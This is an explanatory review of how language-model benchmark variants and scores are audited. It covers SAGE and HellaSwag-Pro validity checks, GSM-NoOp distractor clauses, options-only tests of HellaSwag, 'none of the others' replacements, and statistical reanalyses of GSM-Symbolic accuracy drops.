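About 86% of these variants were valid, so a program that accepted everything would be about 86% accurate. The verifier's accuracy was 90.21%, only about four points higher. Using a larger model did not help. By the same calculation, the version with 1.7 billion parameters rejected about 62% of the invalid variants, and the version with 4 billion rejected about 59%. A version that judged the three criteria separately rejected only about 32%.

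The effect of this leniency depends on what share of the generator's candidates are valid. In the test set, 57 of the 971 accepted variants (6%) were invalid. If only 46% of the candidates had been valid (the HellaSwag-Pro survival rate, taken at face value), the same verifier would have produced a benchmark with 31% invalid variants.

### Pass rates by type

Li and colleagues compare SAGE's pass rates with those of Qwen2.5-Max, a much larger model that they prompted to write variants using the HellaSwag-Pro method.

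| Variant type | SAGE | Prompted Qwen2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario refinement | 56.25% | 45.56% |
| Reverse conversion | 88.75% | 78.24% |
| Negative transformation | 98.75% | 85.44% |
| Problem restatement | 98.75% | 98.61% |
| Sentence ordering | 100% | 98.00% |
| Critical testing | 100% | 96.85% |
| Causal inference | 100% | 97.71% |

Scenario refinement is probably the hardest variant to write because a small change in the context has to make a previously wrong ending correct. For example, few small changes would make it natural for the woman at the barbell to swing and land in "her arms".

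The generator keeps writing until it has 2,400 accepted variants, so a low pass rate does not make a type rarer in the benchmark. It does mean that the verifier checks more faulty candidates and may wrongly accept more of them. If the verifier's overall error rates held for scenario refinement, a pass rate of 56.25% would imply that only about 34% of the candidates were valid and that about 42% of the accepted variants were invalid.

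SAGE's verifier accepted every variant of three types, with about 80 variants per type. This is unexpected because a verifier that wrongly rejects 5.5% of valid variants should reject four or five out of 80 even when all of them are valid. Either its error rates differ considerably between types, or the generator has learned to produce variants that the verifier accepts.

### The manual check of 350 variants

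Only people can settle whether the variants are valid, since a pass rate measures agreement with the verifier. Li and colleagues drew 350 SAGE variants at random, 50 of each type, and checked them by hand against the same three criteria. They report that 86.6% were valid, which corresponds to 303 valid variants and 47 invalid ones.

The usual formula for a 95% margin of error, where *p* is the share of valid variants and *n* the size of the sample, gives:

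1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.866 × 0.134 ÷ 350) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

The true share of valid variants is therefore probably between about 83% and 90%. In a benchmark of 16,800 variants, roughly 1,650 to 2,850 would be invalid. This range accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the people checking the variants.

For a single type, the sample is 50 variants, and the margin of error grows to 9.4 points at the same rate of validity, or to nearly 14 points if only half the variants are valid. That sample is too small to reliably distinguish a type with 45 valid variants out of 50 from one with 41. Even if all 50 passed, up to about 6% of the variants of that type could still be faulty.

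In the SAGE sample, 13% of variants failed the check, compared with 5% in the HellaSwag-Pro sample. The gap is about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so SAGE probably contains more faulty variants, provided that both checks applied the same standard. Li and colleagues, however, describe the quality of SAGE's benchmark as comparable to that of HellaSwag-Pro.

Scenario refinement and critical testing had lower compliance than the other types in the manual check. This was unsurprising for scenario refinement, but the verifier had accepted every critical-testing variant in its own test. The mismatch could mean that the verifier misses some violations of the critical-testing rule, or that the people who checked the sample read the rule more strictly than the original reviewers had.

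Li and colleagues reply that variants breaking the rule for their type usually still change the question in a meaningful and challenging way, so they remain useful for testing robustness. This defence is fair if the aim is only to test models on a wide range of altered questions, because a model should be able to answer a restatement even when it is wrongly labelled as scenario refinement.

Mislabelled variants make it harder to tell from a per-type breakdown which forms of question cause a model trouble. On HellaSwag-Pro's English questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered 34% of scenario refinements and 78% of restatements correctly when the prompt contained only the question. If a fifth of the variants labelled as scenario refinements were really restatements, its score for that type would be 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 78, or about 43%. The model would seem nine points better at handling a changed situation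 only because of the labelling errors.

The reply also doesn't address wrong labels. If the new detail in a scenario refinement doesn't rule out the original ending, that ending is still the best answer, but a model that picks it loses the point. Stronger models are more likely to pick it, so such faults could make them look fragile. The overall figure of 86.6% combines all three criteria, so readers can't judge how much the reply covers without knowing how many of the 47 failures broke only the rule for their type.

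### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

Wrong labels are a particular risk in altered arithmetic problems. *GSM-SEM* (2026) points out that many of the alterations in *GSM-Plus*, a collection of such problems, change the calculation and therefore require a new answer. GSM-NoOp adds a clause that is meant to leave the answer unchanged, so its labels are right only if the clause is irrelevant.

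*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a main dataset that varies the names and numbers in school word problems, and a second, GSM-NoOp, that adds irrelevant details. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

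Models from 2024 scored much lower on GSM-NoOp than on the main dataset. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and the small model Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these drops as a sign that models match patterns from their training data and turn statements into operations without understanding them.

Another explanation is that the models treated the added clauses as relevant because people seldom mention a number in a word problem for no reason. How plausible this is depends on how ambiguous the clauses are. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe a manual review of ten samples per template in the main dataset, but no such review of the added clauses. Some of their printed examples are hard to read as ambiguous. In one, the question gives the current prices of the school supplies Liam has to pay for, then adds that prices were 10% lower last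 year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

Benjamin Sturgeon repeated the experiment in 2026 and published an audited set of clauses on Hugging Face. Apple had not released the original dataset, GSM-NoOp, so Sturgeon had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a new clause for each of 1,000 questions, 945 of which were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classified the clauses as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. Only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) were classified as truly irrelevant.

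One clause that passed describes a 15% discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller purchase. In a clause that failed, three of Qasim's basketball baskets were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly changes his total.

Sturgeon tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy fell almost as much as in the original study when all 945 clauses were included, but only by zero to two percentage points with the 117 that were truly irrelevant, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Better models can't fully explain the smaller drop, because the GPT-4o version tested was the one current in 2024. For these questions at least, most of the apparent failure came from clauses that a sensible reader might also have used.

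It is less certain that the same holds for the original GSM-NoOp. The new clauses are machine-written, and nobody outside the original team could check what share of the old ones would have failed the audit. A similar drop in scores suggests that the old and new clauses are similar, but does not prove it. One 2024 experiment also fits poorly with the idea that models were merely making a reasonable guess about what the questioner wanted. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight GSM-NoOp problems in the prompt, each with a solution that ignored the extra clause. These examples should have made it clear that such clauses were to be ignored, but Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

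The audit depended on the judgement of language models. Claude Opus 4.6 also classified the clauses and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is low, partly because GPT-5.5 was so much stricter. Even if Opus had kept every clause that GPT-5.5 kept, kappa for the decision to keep or reject a clause could not have exceeded about 0.40. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the clauses that Opus kept, so the main result does not depend on exactly how strict the classification is.

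The sample of 117 is also small. At an accuracy of around 95%, its margin of error is about four points, or more after accounting for questions that share a template. A real drop of a few points could therefore have gone unnoticed, although a 30-point drop would have been clear.

A strict audit may also remove difficult clauses along with ambiguous ones. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause stating that some goods were on sale for €12 each "last month". A careful reader would ignore that price if the question gives a current one, just as Liam should ignore last year's prices. If the auditor keeps only obviously irrelevant clauses, the models are tested only on clauses that are easy to ignore. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because the reasoning models it tested became less accurate and wrote longer reasoning as the distracting material became more similar to the question.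 Lengthening the distracting material did not have the same effect on output length. But greater similarity can also make it less clear that the material is irrelevant, so the result doesn't fully separate distraction from ambiguity.

Benchmark designers can avoid relying on an auditor by constructing problems so that the added details are irrelevant. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) represents each problem as a graph of which quantities depend on which others, and adds distracting quantities to the graph before turning it into text. The graph determines whether the answer depends on a given quantity, and a program can check each step of the model's reasoning against it. People would still need to read the finished text, because a quantity that doesn't affect the answer in the graph may look relevant once it appears in a sentence.

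## Tests that remove or replace part of the question

A person who reads a variant may spot a wrong label but miss a pattern that gives the answer away to a model. Researchers look for such patterns by deleting part of the question and testing the model again. For the barbell question, they would remove the story about the woman and leave only the four endings. A model that still picks "stands and lifts the weight over her head" didn't need the story. If it does this across a whole benchmark, much of its score doesn't depend on what the questions ask.

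HellaSwag's predecessor, SWAG, has the same format and did badly on this test. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on the endings alone. It chose the right ending 70.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% when it also had the context and 25% for random guessing.

Later models could answer from the options alone without special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the options from three benchmarks without the questions, plus a few worked examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was higher than always choosing the most common answer letter would give. The highest score was Llama 2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, the only one of the three benchmarks with right answers written by people and wrong ones written by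 a model.

### HellaSwag without its contexts

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. They first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in each question, and two people checked 100 of the questions.

| Fault | Share of questions, according to Gemini | Agreement between the two people |
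|---|---|---|
| At least one implausible wrong ending | 85.1% | 40% |
| Language errors in a wrong ending | 68.6% | 73% |
| Language errors in the context | 30.9% | 78% |
| Language errors in the right ending | 24.1% | 86% |

"Implausible" here means garbled or nonsensical whatever the context, as in an ending that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. The 85.1% figure is uncertain because the two people agreed with each other less often than chance would predict. Gemini also had the official answer, which may have made it more likely to label the other endings implausible. Still, its labels seem to reflect a real difference between the questions. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered 64% of the questions with implausible endings, and its overall accuracy of 62% implies that it got only about half of the others right.

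Gemini also marked 8.0% of the questions as having several right answers. This figure is even less reliable, because the two people's lists of acceptable alternatives hardly overlapped.

Chizhov and colleagues then tested ten models, eight with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. In one condition they deleted the context, and in another they replaced it with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text. The table gives some results for the deleted context.

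| Model and scoring method | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without context | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, log-likelihood | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, log-likelihood | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, generation | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, generation | 86% | 50% | 50% |

On average, 68% of predictions stayed the same without the context, and about 65% did with the filler. Chizhov and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the question text plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. A model can use the context and still give the same answer without it if the context and the style of the endings both favour the right answer. An accurate model's answers with and without the context will also match fairly often by chance. If Qwen's two sets of log-likelihood answers were unrelated, they would still match on about 54% of questions,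 compared with 71% in the experiment. Llama's would match on only about 36%, so its actual 69% is much stronger evidence that the endings decide its answers.

Qwen's log-likelihood accuracy was 37 percentage points above chance with the endings alone, and adding the context raised it by another 22 points.

All ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without the context. Their average accuracy was about 47%, so if their successes had been independent, all ten would have been right on fewer than one question in a thousand. The models must therefore have responded to similar features of the endings. At least one model was right on 75% of the questions, compared with about 94% expected from ten independent guessers.

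One such feature is length. The length correction in log-likelihood scoring can favour long endings, because words become easier to predict as a text goes on. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it was not. But length can't explain the high scores models get when the context is removed. The right ending is the longest in only 23% of questions, so always choosing the longest would do no better than guessing.

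### Contamination and the remaining signal

A model could also succeed without the context because it had seen the questions during training. Chizhov and colleagues argue that this is not the main cause. A model that had memorised the benchmark should reproduce right answers, but many of the predictions that stayed the same without the context were wrong. Three of the small models repeated more wrong answers than right ones. Answers were also no more likely to stay the same when the question closely resembled one in HellaSwag's training set.

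The comparison with the training set is weak evidence because it cannot show whether a model saw the test question itself. Balepur and colleagues ran a more direct experiment. They kept the question but made all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the letter of the correct answer could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. They probably had not simply memorised the letters, though a model might still recognise an ending it had seen before. Chizhov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out contamination in models whose training data is secret.

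They also concede that HellaSwag scores are still somewhat informative, since the official answer is the most plausible ending in the great majority of questions and models that score above chance tend to be more capable. But they object to using HellaSwag alone to rank models by common sense, because the score also reflects sensitivity to grammar, typos and garbled text.

They turned their checks into a software package, BenCheck, which measures answer lengths, the position of the right answer, language errors, and the effects of removing the question or the right answer. They used it to test Google's Gemma 3 12B on other benchmarks. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks and offers two options, accuracy fell only from 86% to 77% without the question. On Winogrande, where the options are single words and leave little room for differences in style, it fell to 50%, which is chance.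 But Gemma had scored only 59% on the full Winogrande questions, so its accuracy was only 9 points above chance to begin with.

### Shortcuts and sensible inference

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be exploiting a flaw in the benchmark, or it may be using the knowledge that the question tests. If the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also use the tested knowledge, by working out that the question is probably about recycling and choosing the soda can because it is recyclable.

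Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined the written reasoning of models that were given only the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% without the questions on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In other cases the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a gap this large suggests that guessing the question helped.

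*BenchMarker*, an auditing tool by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), builds on this distinction. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and fail to reconstruct what it asked. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options, but only 6% met this stricter definition. On MMLU, 12% met it.

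HellaSwag did worse, at 31%. The method may be too strict here, because a model can identify a sensible ending without being able to reconstruct the story before it. Even so, the endings alone reveal the answer in these questions, whether by style or by sense. With the full text, ten models were slightly less accurate on the flagged HellaSwag questions than on the rest (74% against 79%), so finding a shortcut in a question doesn't by itself show that the shortcut raised a model's score.

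Attempts to repair a benchmark can make some flaws more common. *BenchMarker* reports that GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, cut the share of questions with several right answers from 18% to 4%. But grammatical mismatches between context and endings rose from 68% to 79%, and shortcuts from 31% to 34%. The 18% reported for HellaSwag is more than twice Gemini's 8.0%, which shows how much the results of such audits depend on the model and instructions used.

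### Replacing the right answer

Researchers can also remove the right answer instead of the question. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced it with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. In the MMLU question about selling shares to the public, this option would replace "corporation", and the model would have to reject the three remaining types of business. Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that a model can't solve such a question from memory, because the new answer has no connection with the subject.

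Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 57% of its original value. GPT-4o went from 84% to 58%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops rely most on memorisation.

Their own comparisons give this only limited support. They repeated the test on university entrance questions that had never been public, and accuracy still fell by 50%. Memorised test questions can't explain that drop. The drop on MMLU was seven points larger, but that difference could have other causes, such as the subjects or the number of options. They also report larger drops in a benchmark's original language than in translation, as one would expect if models had memorised the original wording. But the average drop was slightly larger in translation for both sets (58.4% against 56.9% for MMLU, and 50.2% against 49.8%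 for the entrance questions).

The replacement also makes the task harder, as in critical testing, because the model has to reject every other option instead of choosing the best one. If it judges each wrong option correctly 90% of the time, independently of the rest, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. Educators have long advised against "none of the above", and the writing rules behind *BenchMarker* count it as a flaw. Sánchez Salido and colleagues did not test people on the altered questions, so nobody knows how much people's scores would also drop.

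GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is also too low to be explained by missing knowledge alone, since guessing would score about 25%. The model seems to have avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary tests that "none of the others" is usually wrong. Learning this habit is different from remembering the answer to a particular question. The weak model Llama 2 7B fell only from 40% to 29%, a smaller percentage drop than GPT-4o's, because it was already close to chance.

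A fairer experiment would also include questions in which "none of the others" replaces a wrong option. Researchers could then tell whether a model avoids the phrase in general or fails to notice that the right answer is missing. Critical testing can't distinguish these explanations either, because its added option is always correct.

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tested three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each benchmark. They compared several changes to the same questions: masking every word of the question, replacing the right answer with "No Answer", and replacing the wrong options with names of cities.

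| Benchmark | Unaltered | Question masked | Right answer replaced | Wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% | 36.5% | 98.5% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% | 17.1% | 98.6% |
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% | 40.8% | 99.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% | 32.4% | 99.1% |

Masking the question reduced accuracy least on HellaSwag, consistent with the earlier studies. HellaSwag also lost the smallest share of its accuracy, about half, when the right answer was replaced. It should have lost the largest share if that change exposed shallow answering in general. Models may find it easier to reject three options when those options are badly written, in which case the drop depends on the quality of the wrong options as well as on the model.

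With city names as the wrong options, the models' accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.2% to 98.6%, although they knew no more about law or medicine than before. A variant with weak wrong options can therefore make a model look knowledgeable and robust even when it is neither.

### What the variants inherit

Variants of HellaSwag questions reuse many of the original endings. A model that ignored the context and always picked the most sensible-sounding ending would do well on the original questions, and its results on the variants would depend on where the options came from.

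| Variant type | Source of the options | Likely result of picking the most sensible ending |
|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | Old wrong endings; reworded right ending | Right |
| Scenario refinement | All four old endings, with a formerly wrong one now right | Wrong |
| Negative transformation | An old, implausible ending is right; the old right ending and two new sensible ones are wrong | Wrong |
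| Critical testing | All four old endings, plus "none of the above" | Wrong |
| Reverse conversion | Old context as the right option; three new contexts | Depends on the new contexts |
| Causal inference | Four new reasons | Depends on the new reasons |
| Sentence ordering | Strings of digits | No better than chance |

This model would do well on restatement and very badly on negation and scenario refinement, much as Li and colleagues found with real models on HellaSwag-Pro. Artifacts in the original questions could therefore explain part of both the high OA and the low ARA. Ignoring the context is a real failure, but it would not show that the model lacks knowledge about barbells. Restatement may even strengthen the artifact, because a modern model rewrites the right ending while the wrong ones keep the clumsy wording of a much older model.

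The Chinese half of HellaSwag-Pro allows a rough comparison because Qwen-Max wrote both the right and the wrong endings of the original questions, so a model cannot find the right ending by telling human text from machine text. RLA was lower in Chinese than in English for 27 of the 29 models in the main results. For Llama 3 70B, it was 17.1 points in Chinese and 31.2 in English. This difference is consistent with artifacts inflating scores on the English originals, but the two halves also differ in language, topics and how Li and colleagues selected the wrong endings.

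### What generation adds

New answer options can introduce new cues to the correct answer. For causal inference, the instructions to SAGE's generator require nine "obviously wrong options" that contain "wrong common sense". They also require options of similar format and length, which should prevent one common cue, but SAGE's verifier doesn't check whether the wrong options are plausible.

Li and colleagues' printed variants of the MMLU business question show the result. The causal version asks why the three founders should choose a corporation. In one wrong answer, a corporation "eliminates all personal tax obligations", and in another it "automatically" prevents "any form of personal liability", even for fraud. Experienced test takers distrust such absolute wording. The right answer is worded more modestly (a corporation "can" issue shares to the public) and repeats the question's words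 about raising capital.

The negated version asks which structure the founders should not adopt, and offers an LLC, a corporation, a joint-stock company and a public limited company. The LLC is the right answer and also the odd one out, since the other three are standard forms for companies with shareholders. Negated questions tend to have this pattern because the rule for making them puts one unsuitable option among three suitable ones. In the negated barbell question, for example, all three wrong endings involve lifting and the right one does not. Models' very low scores on negation suggest that they seldom exploit this cue, so a cue that people can see may not help a model.

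Other cues come from a match between the question and an option, like the founders' names in the reversed version. In the scenario refinement, the founders want a "partnership-based structure" that limits liability, which nearly states the right answer, LLP (limited liability partnership). A model that tends to pick digits in counting order would also solve the unshuffled ordering variant.

### An options-only test of the variants

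The main experiments on HellaSwag-Pro and SAGE do not include an options-only test. The audits by Chizhov and colleagues, Song and Park, and Balepur and colleagues cover the original HellaSwag, not these variants.

Researchers could easily run such a test by giving a model only the options for each variant, scoring it as in the main experiment, and reporting the results by type. For causal inference, accuracy well above 25% would suggest that the wrong reasons are too easy to rule out. Researchers would then need to find out whether the model had ruled them out by their absolute wording or by using its knowledge of corporations. For sentence ordering, the digits alone contain no information about the story, so a score above chance would mean that some orders are correct too often. For negation, a score far below 25% would show that the model tends to choose sensible endings even without a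 context. Its failure on the full question would then be partly a failure to use the context to override that tendency.

The test would miss the repeated names and the description of an LLP, because removing the question also removes those cues. To find them, researchers could keep the question but change the names or describe the LLP less directly.

Scenario refinement already partly controls for models that choose by the endings alone. An original question and its refinement offer the same four endings but have different right answers, so such a model will pick the same ending both times and can't be right on both. Balepur and colleagues recommend paired questions for this reason. CRA calculated for scenario refinement alone would measure how often a model gets both questions right. If the labels are correct, a high value would be good evidence that the model uses the context.

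## Reanalyses and experiments that control for difficulty

A variant can be harder than the original question even if its label is correct and its options don't give away the answer. A model's accuracy would then fall even if it used all its knowledge. Researchers can test for this by giving people the same questions, or by altering a second set of questions that differs from the first in one known respect.

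### The human baseline in HellaSwag-Pro

Crowd workers who tried HellaSwag-Pro scored 95.99% on the originals and 96.92% on the variants, so Li and colleagues consider the variants no harder. The workers scored slightly higher on the variants in both languages, by 1.4 percentage points in Chinese and 0.5 in English.

The human baseline is convincing evidence that negated questions are much harder for models than for people. Models averaged 9% on these questions. The human sample included 50 of them, and even if every human error on the variants had fallen on those 50, people would have scored about 78% on them.

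For the overall drop, the baseline is weaker, because people score so close to 100% that a real change in difficulty would barely show. The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, gives the probability that a test taker of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty d:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Under this formula, an increase in difficulty that lowers a person's score from 96% to 91% lowers a model's from 70% to about 50%. Qwen2.5-72B fell by about that much on HellaSwag-Pro, from 71% to 51%. The best estimate is still that people find the variants no harder. But with only 50 original questions, the margin of error for the difference between the two human scores is nearly six points, so the results are just about compatible with an increase in difficulty that lowers human scores by almost five points.

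People and models also do not necessarily find the same questions hard. Li and colleagues used this difference when writing their Chinese originals. They had a model rewrite wrong endings, kept the rewritten endings that misled other models, and had people remove any that were too hard for humans. They replaced 2,451 samples this way, repeating the procedure until models did about as badly on the Chinese questions as on the English ones. The rules for writing variants could unintentionally have the same effect, making questions harder for models while keeping them easy for people.

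Some of the rules, including the one for restatement, make questions harder by design. In critical testing, Li and colleagues kept changes to the context small "to increase difficulty".

Comparing models with people is still the right way to test whether models are less robust than people, and a question that is hard only for models is evidence that they are. The comparison gives much less support to the claim that models lack knowledge.

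### GSM-Symbolic and its conclusion about reasoning

Difficulty is easier to study in arithmetic, where it depends partly on features that a program can count. GSM-Symbolic starts from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls were in the tube (14).

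Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 such problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with slots, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 sets of 100 variants. They tested 25 models and found that scores varied from set to set. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scores on the best and worst sets differed by about 15 points. Scores tended to be higher on the original problems than on the variants, often by more than one standard deviation of the scores on the 50 sets. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

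Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training. They also hypothesised that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning. Their argument holds only if the variants are as easy as the originals for anyone who can reason, and they say they chose number ranges close to those in GSM8K for this reason.

### How much variation chance would produce

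*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 critique on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, disputes that the variation is surprising and that the evidence shows a drop.

A model that makes occasional arithmetic mistakes will score differently on different sets of questions even if it reasons the same way every time. If it answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(N × p × (1 − p)). Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the variants, so for sets of 100 questions the standard deviation would be 3.8 questions. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores would typically differ by about 17 points, slightly more than the 15 that Mirzadeh and colleagues observed.

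The same formula also explains their finding that scores varied more when they added clauses to the problems. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so variation grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. Extra clauses also add calculations. A model that gets each calculation right 95% of the time will get three right 86% of the time and five right 77% of the time, even if it understands the text equally well.

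The ICLR Blogposts analysis then tested the drop for each model separately. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), and Llama3-8b did significantly better.

Two of these four results may come from errors in the published scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same variant score, 25.6%, for Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although their scores on the original questions differ by 17 points. They also list the same variant score, 74.6%, for both versions of Llama3-8b. When other researchers later reran the models, Gemma-7b scored almost the same on the originals and variants, and Llama3-8b did worse on the variants.

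Testing many models together can reveal a drop too small to detect in any single model. The ICLR Blogposts analysis used seven models, one from each family, because models from the same family tend to make similar mistakes. It found evidence of a real drop with the largest model of each family (p = 0.023, where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no drop) and slightly weaker evidence with the smallest (p = 0.039).

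However, models from different families all answered the same 100 original questions. If those versions happen to be easier than other versions of the same problems, every model will do better on them. Agreement among models is therefore good evidence that the originals are easier for models in general, but it doesn't show whether that is because the models have seen them or because of the numbers in them.

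### Why 5,000 answers are not 5,000 pieces of evidence

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models, which gave them each model's answer to every question as well as the totals. They could then address the non-independence of variants of the same template, which the earlier analysis could only point out.

A model that can solve the toy problem with one set of numbers will probably solve it with others. Gemma-2-27b-it, a Google model, got every version right or every version wrong for 56% of the templates. If this were true of all the templates, the 5,000 variants would contain no more information than 100 questions, and a margin of error that treated them as 5,000 independent questions would be about seven times too small. On the other hand, comparing each original with its own 50 variants removes the effect of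 the large differences in difficulty between problems.

Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model, a type of regression that handles grouped data. In the usual notation it reads:

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. "Id" is the number of the template, and the term (1|Id) gives every template its own baseline difficulty. Written out, the formula is:

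log-odds of a right answer = a + b × Variant + u(template)

The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. From an original to a variant of the same template, the odds are multiplied by e^b, the odds ratio, which was 0.23 for Phi-2. If Phi-2 had an 80% chance of solving an original, its odds would be 4 to 1. On a variant they would be 0.92 to 1, a 48% chance.

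To measure the uncertainty of each estimate, Długosz and colleagues repeated the calculation 2,000 times, each time drawing templates at random from the original 100 and keeping all versions of a template together. They had first used a single fit for each model, but some of those fits did not converge. That method had also found significant results for two more models.

In the revised analysis, the drop was significant for eight of the 20 models. With 20 separate tests, about one should be significant by chance. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant, with accuracy falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

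The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. With only 100 original questions, the method can't reliably detect a drop of that size in a single model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points and Mathstral-7B lost 6.9, but only Mathstral's drop was significant. The results fit a small drop in many models about as well as they fit a larger drop in a few. They still undermine general conclusions about language models drawn from the GSM-Symbolic scores, because for most models the drop is too uncertain to need a special explanation.

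These doubts don't apply to GSM-NoOp, where the drop was significant for every model. The dispute there is about whether the added clauses are irrelevant.

### Larger numbers in the variants

A drop in score can also be real but unrelated to reasoning. The printed template for the toy problem draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200. The original values, 62 and 14, are below these ranges, so the template cannot produce the original problem.

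The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated how this affects accuracy. In a test of plain addition, Phi-3.5-mini was right about 95% of the time with two-digit numbers and about 92% with three-digit ones. These rates imply that it would get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference would account for most of the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8b-instruct, which adds more reliably, the difference was only 0.8 points. However, the calculation covers only one template, and the other 99 may differ.

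Długosz and colleagues compared all the numbers and found that those in the variants are larger overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded. The largest gap between the two distributions is 12 percentage points.

To control for this, they gave every question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in its text. Each additional digit adds about one to the total. One variant of the toy problem has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all.

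| Version | Calculation | Number load |
|---|---|---|
| Original | log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 | 5.14 |
| Variant | log 71 + log 47 + log 30 + log 238 = 1.85 + 1.67 + 1.48 + 2.38 | 7.38 |

For Phi-2, each extra unit of number load multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76. The 2.24 extra units in this variant would multiply them by 0.54, lowering a 50% chance of a right answer to about 35%.

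Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's failure on this variant shows how hard it can be to classify an error. The model made an arithmetic slip when it added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained a mistake. Subtracting in the wrong order was a different kind of error, because 238 − 158 would at least have given a possible number of balls.

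Długosz and colleagues then added number load to the mixed model, so that b measured the difference between an original and a variant with equally large numbers. The table covers the eight models whose drop was significant before this step. An odds ratio of 1 means no drop.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number load | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
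| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
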